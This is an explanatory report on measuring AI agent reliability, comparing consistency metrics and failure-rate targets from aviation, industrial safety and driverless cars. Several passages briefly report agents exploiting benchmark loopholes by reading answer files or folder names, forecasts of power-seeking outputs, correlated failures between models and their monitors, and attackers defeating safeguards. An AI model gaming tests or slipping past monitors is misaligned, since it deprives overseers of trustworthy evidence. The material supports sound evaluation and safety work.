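Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes of inconsistency in computer-use agents, starting with randomness in the model's choices. They set the temperature to zero and used software that gives the same output regardless of what else the server is processing. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. OpenCUA's success rate in the same test was 25.9%, so it still failed to repeat many of its successes. Small differences on the screen may partly explain this. When they made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment, pass^3 for Claude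 Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Clearer instructions led to more success. Many tasks had several reasonable interpretations, but the grader accepted only one. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check.

| Model | Success rate, original → clarified | pass^3, original → clarified | Chance of repeating a success twice, original → clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
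| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | 79% → 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | 87% → 92% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | 70% → 69% |

The last column is pass^3 divided by the success rate. It gives the chance that two more trials at a task succeed when one already has, which helps to separate consistency from average performance. GPT-5, Claude and Kimi all succeeded more often, but only GPT-5 and Claude also became more consistent.

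Part of the original inconsistency therefore came from the test, because an agent could fail by choosing a sensible interpretation that differed from the one being graded. Real requests are often ambiguous too, but users seldom have a grading script that shows what they left out. The researchers also tried a simulated user who explained what was wrong after each failure and allowed up to five retries. Pass^3 reached 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. It was lower when the agents were told only that they had failed, at 55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%.

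The last possible cause was the choice of strategy. The researchers had each agent draw up a plan from its earlier trials, reuse it and refine it. Reusing a plan can make an agent repeat a poor approach as well as a good one. After two rounds of refinement, GPT-5's pass^3 on the clarified tasks had risen from 57.6% to 65.1%. Kimi's rose by about four points, and Claude's did not rise.

### How many runs a comparison needs

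Mixed results on individual tasks make the overall score vary between runs of a benchmark, by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the ten-run experiments on SWE-bench Verified. The number of runs needed to detect a real difference between two systems is approximately:

runs per system = 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference to detect)²

The factor 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. The number of runs needed to detect a one-point improvement ranges from 8 with the smallest standard deviation they observed (0.7 points) to 51 with the largest (1.8 points).

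*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the 2.2-to-6.0-point spread depends on the agents and tasks, and above all on the number of tasks. A benchmark with 50 tasks of the same kind instead of 500 would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, and ten identical runs would typically differ by up to 15 points.

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between more tasks and more trials per task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses only one task, with 52 runs for each pairing of coding agent and model. It measures the quality of the finished work on a continuous scale, so it can detect variation among runs that would all pass. This design can measure consistency on that task precisely, but not how consistent the agents are on other tasks.

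### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency from p, the observed success rate on each task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

With five trials per task, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. The score equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of trials that succeed, so it falls as the variance between trials rises. System B scores 1. System A's expected score approaches 0.36 as the number of trials grows.

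A system that fails every task every time also scores 1 on outcome consistency. This is deliberate, because predictable failures are easier to plan around. But the score alone cannot show whether a system is useful, and a fault in the test can raise it. In the preprint's version of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants, a missing software component made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent.

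The researchers fixed that fault and also corrected the formula after the preprint, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The original formula gave 0 to every task whose results were not unanimous, so a system that succeeded four times in five scored the same for consistency as one that succeeded three times in five. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

The old scores were the share of tasks on which all trials agreed. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists old scores from 0.31 to 0.77. Under the new formula, the 0.31 would rise to between 0.34 and 0.56, and the 0.77 to between 0.78 and 0.85, depending on how the trials split on the other tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, the corrected scores of the 15 models in the final study range from 0.55 to 0.87. Anyone who compares old scores with new ones could mistake the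 correction for an improvement in the models.

The corrected formula still overstates consistency when there are few trials. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five trials can't split evenly between successes and failures, and the average score is 0.2. With three trials, the average is 0.33.

Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, although the paper presents its measures as independent of accuracy. If a model fails nearly every attempt, its outcomes can't vary much. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, has an average success rate of 12.9% on GAIA, so its outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.55. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, averages 62.8%, so its outcome consistency could be as low as 0.07. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.84 for outcome consistency and GPT-5.5 scores 0.60.

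The variance split from the first section gives a fairer comparison. About 64% of the variance in Claude 3 Haiku's results lies between tasks, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5. The older model was slightly more predictable from task to task, but most of its lead on the published measure comes from failing so often. The same effect may partly explain the researchers' finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

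On τ-bench, the differences in outcome consistency are too small to interpret. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.829 at a success rate of 79.5%. The equivalent pages give 0.795 at 60.3% for GPT-5.2 and 0.761 at 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. All six figures match three trials on each of 26 tasks, although the paper describes five trials per task. If there were three, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven.

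### Reliability over two years of rising accuracy

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study, which covers models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench in which an earlier audit had found no errors.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated trials have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
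| Robustness | Whether success survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, separates successes from failures, and does well on a combined measure of both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

An overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

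The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but several did much worse when the instructions were paraphrased. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each trial but in a different order. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates over time, but it did not become a consistently better guide to which tasks they would fail.

Whether the overall gain in reliability is small depends partly on how it is expressed. Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest reliability score on the tracker, 0.69, and the leading model has 0.87. The leading model's score is 26% higher, and its shortfall from a perfect score is 58% smaller. Its error rate is 70% lower, at 25.4% compared with 83.3%. The gains in reliability and accuracy are much closer when measured as reductions in shortfall and error than they look on a chart of the scores.

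The separate parts of the score better support the researchers' conclusion. Between those two models, robustness rises only from 0.92 to 0.94 and consistency from 0.72 to 0.82. Predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84 and accounts for about three quarters of the overall gain. Higher accuracy alone could explain much of that rise. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 with the older model's success rate and 0.79 with the newer one's, without getting any better at predicting when it would fail.

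The researchers list several limits to their study. They used two benchmarks and only one agent program for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Their choice of measures was partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy.

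On GAIA, agents could also find the answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites, and they could tell from folder names which benchmark they were taking. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version.

### Whether high accuracy makes consistency redundant

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in consistency as much as System A and System B do, so working on accuracy alone may not make a system consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they consider this irrelevant to current systems, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep introducing harder benchmarks as models improve.

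In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an agent that is right 99% of the time is not accurate enough for high-stakes work without human supervision if its failures are completely unpredictable. They think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering in such work. They do not derive these figures, but the formula for pass^k shows why the required accuracy is in that range.

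| Success rate | pass^100, random failures | pass^1,000, random failures | Any k, fixed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 80% |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 99.999% |

When failures are random, the chance of a flawless record depends on the error rate multiplied by the number of uses. At 99% accuracy, an agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses. At 99.999%, that chance is 0.1%, so it hardly matters whether failures are random or fixed. But over 100,000 uses, an agent with 99.999% accuracy also has a 63% chance of failing at least once. High accuracy therefore makes consistency redundant only up to a certain number of uses.

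The agents in the study fall well short of the proposed range. GPT-5.5's error rate on τ-bench is 20.5%, which is about 200 times the 0.1% allowed at 99.9% accuracy and about 20,000 times the 0.001% allowed at the strict end of the range. The study does not include models released after May 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this range, though they admit they could be wrong. If the agents' reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Progress would then be steady when measured in nines but would flatten on a chart of percentages. Data from agents that still fail a fifth of their tasks can't show which projection is right.

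The researchers acknowledge that more consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that always follows the same plan may miss a better one. But consistency helps when a failed attempt does damage before anyone can check it. System B's owner can avoid giving it the 20 tasks it fails, while System A's owner would have to review every action.

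## Failure-rate targets in safety engineering and the testing they need

Rabanser and colleagues propose 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised high-stakes work, which would allow between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. Some targets in safety engineering are far stricter. Aviation regulators, for example, accept a fault that would destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers state such targets as failure rates because failures cause the harm, and because success rates of 99.9999% and 99.9999999% look almost the same. Showing that a system meets a target is hard because it takes many trials. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, even if none of them fails.

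### Units of failure

A failure rate needs a unit, such as failures per task, per hour or per mile. An AI agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks will fail about once every 200 hours if it does 50 tasks an hour, and about once a year if it does 27 a day. Exposure is the number of uses, hours or miles over which the rate applies:

expected failures = failure rate × exposure

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, match the measure to the way a system can do harm.

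| Measure | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour | The system constantly controls something dangerous | Flight controls |
| Probability of failure on demand | The system acts only when something else has gone wrong | Emergency shutdown of a reactor |
| Probability of a mission without failure | The job has a natural length | A single flight |
| Availability | The loss grows with the time out of service | A telephone switch |

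Littlewood and Strigini point out that dangerous flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe the risk better than a rate per hour. Ten one-hour flights include ten times as many take-offs and landings as one ten-hour flight.

A rate also depends on what counts as one event. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, illustrates this with national crash figures for 2022. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. A fleet as safe as the average driver would seem to crash about 1.8 times as often if its rate were compared with the first.

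Reporting miles per crash instead of crashes per mile can also mislead. Suppose one car improves from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash, and another improves from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. Waymo therefore reports crashes per million miles.

### Severity and the allowed rate

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a range of allowed rates for dangerous failures, in which the system does not protect people when it should. An unnecessary shutdown does not count. The standard uses a probability of failure per demand for systems that have to act at most once a year, and a rate of failure per hour for the rest. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*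 both give the ranges per demand. Engineers Ireland also gives the risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the probability of failure.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
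| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales fit together because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A system that faces one demand a year and fails one demand in ten fails about once in ten years, or about 10⁻⁵ times an hour. (Rabanser and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ as the limit for SIL 4, but per demand that is the strict end of the range. A system qualifies once it is below 10⁻⁴.)

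The required level depends on the harm a failure could cause. Suppose pressure in a chemical tank would reach a dangerous level once in ten years without protection, and the operator may accept an explosion at most once in 50,000 years. The safety system then has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, which puts it in SIL 3.

Aviation rules explicitly link severity to probability. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts faults in large aircraft by their worst effects.

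| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of 100. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at the figure of one in a billion. Aircraft systems were thought to cause about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could each cause a fatal accident, so they divided one in 10 million by 100.

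A target of one failure in a billion flight hours is less extreme than it sounds, because airlines fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 faults occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes in that time.

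Besides its numerical target, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, so designers have to add backups. A backup can break without anyone noticing. One FAA limit is that the rate of such a hidden failure, multiplied by the time it could go unnoticed, should not exceed one in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours therefore needs a check at least every 100 hours.

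### Availability and error budgets

Operators of online services usually set targets for availability, the share of time a service works. Three nines (99.9%) allow 8.8 hours of downtime a year, four nines (99.99%) allow 53 minutes, and five nines (99.999%) allow about five minutes. Littlewood and Strigini cite an air traffic control computer that was allowed three seconds of downtime a year. They also mention telephone switches in the US Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990.

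An error budget is the amount of failure that a target allows over a given period. A service with 10 million requests a month and a target of 99.9% has a budget of 10,000 failed requests. Google's engineers popularized using this budget to decide when to release changes. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains, but must work on reliability once they have used it up. A faulty update that makes 1% of requests fail for three days would use the whole month's budget.

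Error budgets work well when failures are similar and do little harm. A service with 99.9% availability might be down for 8.8 hours once a year, or for one second in every 1,000. For air traffic control, Littlewood and Strigini think that rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, and that some wrong outputs may be worse than either.

An AI agent's failures can differ even more in severity. Version D in the running example succeeds 99.9% of the time, so it fails about 1,000 times in a million tasks. If 990 of those failures are unhelpful answers and ten are deleted customer databases, a single limit on all failures would hide the deletions, which matter most. The deletions need their own limit, and confirming a rate of one in 100,000 takes far more testing than confirming one in 1,000.

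### The rule of three

A system that has never failed in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

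upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% at 95% confidence, so the system could still fail once in 35 uses. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. The bound is 3 divided by the number of trials or hours at 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by that number at 99% confidence.

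Any failure during the test raises the number of trials needed.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 170,000 |

A system that only just meets its target is very likely to fail this kind of test. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. That chance rises to 37% at a failure rate of one in 30,000, and to 74% at one in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of passing, the system would need a failure rate of about one in 585,000, almost 60 times lower than the rate the test is meant to show.

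The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If a grader misses half of them, the test needs 60,000 trials instead of 30,000. False alarms inflate the failure count, much as label errors do on benchmarks. A grader that wrongly flags one in 1,000 good responses as a failure would produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials, and someone would have to check each one.

### Why testing alone falls short

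Butler and Finelli studied aircraft-control software at NASA. In their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli say such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

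Programmers fix bugs as they find them, but extrapolating from the resulting improvement still gives impractically long testing times. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would cause failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

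Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing finds the common bugs early, so the ones that remain are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

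They also worked out what an observer with no other information should expect after a clean test:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = hours already run ÷ (hours already run + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. A 50% chance of running for another billion hours without a failure would require a billion failure-free hours first.

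Fast computers have weakened one part of this argument. Butler and Finelli already accepted that testers could take about 1.3 years to check a system that needs to act only once a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. These doubts apply directly to language models, since a developer can run millions of test conversations but cannot have experts read them all.

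Standards deal with the gap mainly by prescribing how engineers should work. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 but accepts that very high reliability is hard to show this way. The standard asks for stricter development practices at higher levels. The FAA takes a similar approach to systems too complex to test exhaustively. Good practice probably helps, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that experts still could not agree on what failure rate a system achieves by following the practices for a given level. Meanwhile, targets had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for a reactor 20 years earlier.

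### Test driving and driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

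Comparing two similar rates takes much longer. If driverless cars really caused 20% fewer deaths, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same comparison would take 161 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that such estimates use the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The problem is small in Kalra and Paddock's main examples, which involve dozens of deaths, but serious for larger safety improvements. For cars that cause 80% fewer deaths, one of their formulas gives 78 million miles of testing. This can't be right, because even cars that caused no deaths would need 275 million.

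Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Average US drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. So even with no deaths, the upper bound on the cars' death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly too high to show an improvement on the 2013 US average.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Its 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 99%, and the interval for crashes with any injury is about 79% to 85%. Both intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but not in the human rate.

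The results by city show that a 100% reduction can be weak evidence. The table gives approximate numbers of serious crashes, inferred from Waymo's rates, and upper bounds calculated from those numbers.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes | Reported reduction | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
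| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 94% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 100% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 100% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 100% | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Atlanta, the upper bound is higher than the human rate, so the perfect record there is too short to show that the cars are safer. San Francisco has the most serious crashes but far stronger evidence that the cars are safer.

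Confidence intervals account only for random variation. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes, and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, a larger change than the confidence interval allows for. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. But it leaves crashes out of that category until it has a police report, and adding one missing crash would raise its count by a third. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

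### Using evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock base their calculation only on a car's mileage, leaving out everything else known about it. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked their problem said it was more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier evidence, because nobody would build an autonomous car without taking many precautions.

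Bayesian methods combine the two, but the answer depends on the starting belief. Conservative Bayesian methods limit this problem by asking for only part of that belief and assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, from the design and from simulations, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable assumption is that it is exactly a tenth if they are right, and only just above the human rate if they are wrong. After n miles without a death:

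odds that the car is safer = starting odds × e^(n × difference between the two rates)

The starting odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. With the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes about 76 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million required by the rule of three. If the engineers were only 50% confident at the start, they would need 300 million, slightly more than the rule requires. Prior evidence therefore saves a lot of testing only when it is strong.

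High confidence that a system is reliable enough is hard to justify, even from a perfect track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all ten of its projects. With no other information, the chance that the next project succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the company knows the old ones succeeded.

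Even with 92% confidence at the start, testing to the aviation target is not feasible. If engineers are 92% sure that a system fails less than once in 10 billion hours, and want to be 99% sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours, by the same formula they would still need about 2.4 billion hours without a failure.

### Redundancy and monitoring in use

Engineers can use redundancy to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that vote on each output, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion inputs. Testers can measure the failure rate of each version and use it to calculate the failure rate of the system.

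The calculation is wrong if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Suppose two versions each fail half the time on the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Each has a failure rate of 0.5%. They fail together on 0.25% of inputs, which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent.

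Tests may not reveal the problem. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions should fail together once in 10 billion hours but do so once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Redundancy still helps, though. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that several versions can be more reliable than one.

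The remaining option is to release a system gradually and keep counting failures. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini add that regulators could set a less strict target for a system's early life, as long as they openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. The rule of three shows how the possible number of failures grows with use. After n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of failures in the next m uses is 3m ÷ n. After 30,000 such uses, the bound is one failure for the next 10,000 uses and 100 failures for the next million.

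Monitoring detects a failure only after it happens, so it suits harms that are limited or reversible. It also depends on someone recognizing the failure. People notice a car crash, but they may never learn that a model gave them wrong medical advice or left a security hole in their code.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A tester can estimate how likely a language model is to give a harmful response even if it has not given one, which is a kind of evidence that a car's mileage does not provide. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimated the probability that a model would respond to each query with a particular unwanted behaviour. It found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so a small test can predict how high it will be in a much larger set.

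In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one-in-100-million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing instructions for a weapon, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a one-in-100 chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one in ten. A tester who only counted harmful responses would probably have seen none in the first 1,000 queries.

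The forecasts predicted several unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. This is a large gain over the rule of three, which gives no information about a failure until that failure has had a fair chance to occur. The published evidence supports a forecast from 1,000 queries to a million, but not from 1,000 to a billion. Small errors in a trend grow as the trend is extended, and a tenfold error would move a safety system by a whole integrity level. The method also requires the unwanted behaviour to be defined in advance, so it can't forecast kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

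### What carries over poorly to AI systems

All these calculations hold only if future use resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a program in one environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another. The problem is worse for a general-purpose AI system, because people keep finding new uses for it. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 medical questions and never on anything else. If 1% of test questions are medical, its measured failure rate is one in 100,000. If 20% of users' questions are medical, the failure rate in use is 20 times as high.

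The system also changes, and retraining a model to fix one failure may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to be confident in a repaired program is to run it for a long time without seeing a failure from the repair. A new AI model differs from the last one in far more ways than a program with one corrected line, so the old model's failure-free record is weak evidence about the new one. Waymo has a similar problem because its 271 million miles cover more than one version of its software.

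Shared causes of failure are also more common in AI systems than in aircraft. An aircraft can have separate power supplies and wiring so that one fault does not spread. Every copy of an AI model has the same weaknesses, so an input that defeats one copy will often defeat the rest. A second model that checks the first may have learned from much of the same data. The FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. Under that rule, a thousand copies of a model, or a model and a closely related monitor, would often count as one component with no backup.

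The largest difference is that some people look for failures on purpose. The FAA's definition of external events covers storms and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, and Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their reliability measures. A failure rate per use is based on the assumption that dangerous inputs turn up by chance. If one input in a billion defeats a safeguard, ordinary users may never find it, but an attacker who does can use it every time and share it with others. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with a weaker and a stronger automated attacker and found that the rate also depends on the attacker's skill. For such failures, the useful measure is the effort an attacker needs, such as the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work or the cost, and a test supports a claim only about attackers no better than those in the test.

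## Choosing measures for deployment thresholds and safety cases

A company needs a way to get from a test result to a decision about releasing a system. One way is a deployment threshold, a result fixed in advance that the system must reach or stay below before the company may use it in a given way. Another is a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The right measure depends on what the argument has to show.

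### Claims, arguments and evidence

The nuclear, railway and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In the template, a claim is a statement about the world, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

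The main claim is too broad to test, so the template narrows it in steps:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It does not help a technical person without security training to attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. With the model's help, such a person stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of hacking exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them.
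4. The test results are below that level, and the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

The second claim follows from the first only if the developer has picked the right scenarios, and the third follows from the second only if the exercises predict success in real attacks. The template lists reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, next to that claim. One defeater is that developers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly.

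Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities to claims. Doubts about the claims would then compound, as errors do in a long task. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. The system may still be safe if one claim is false, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

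### Claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer making an inability argument claims that a model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. In the standard form given by *Safety Cases* (2024), a red team (people who act as attackers) designs tasks that anyone would need to be able to do to cause the harm. The developer then shows that the model fails them even after extra training on such tasks.

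When the hazard is that a model succeeds at a task, the safety case needs an upper bound on the success rate, and a low average is not enough. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A 30% success rate would be poor for an office assistant, but a single success is enough to show that the model can complete the simulated attack. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

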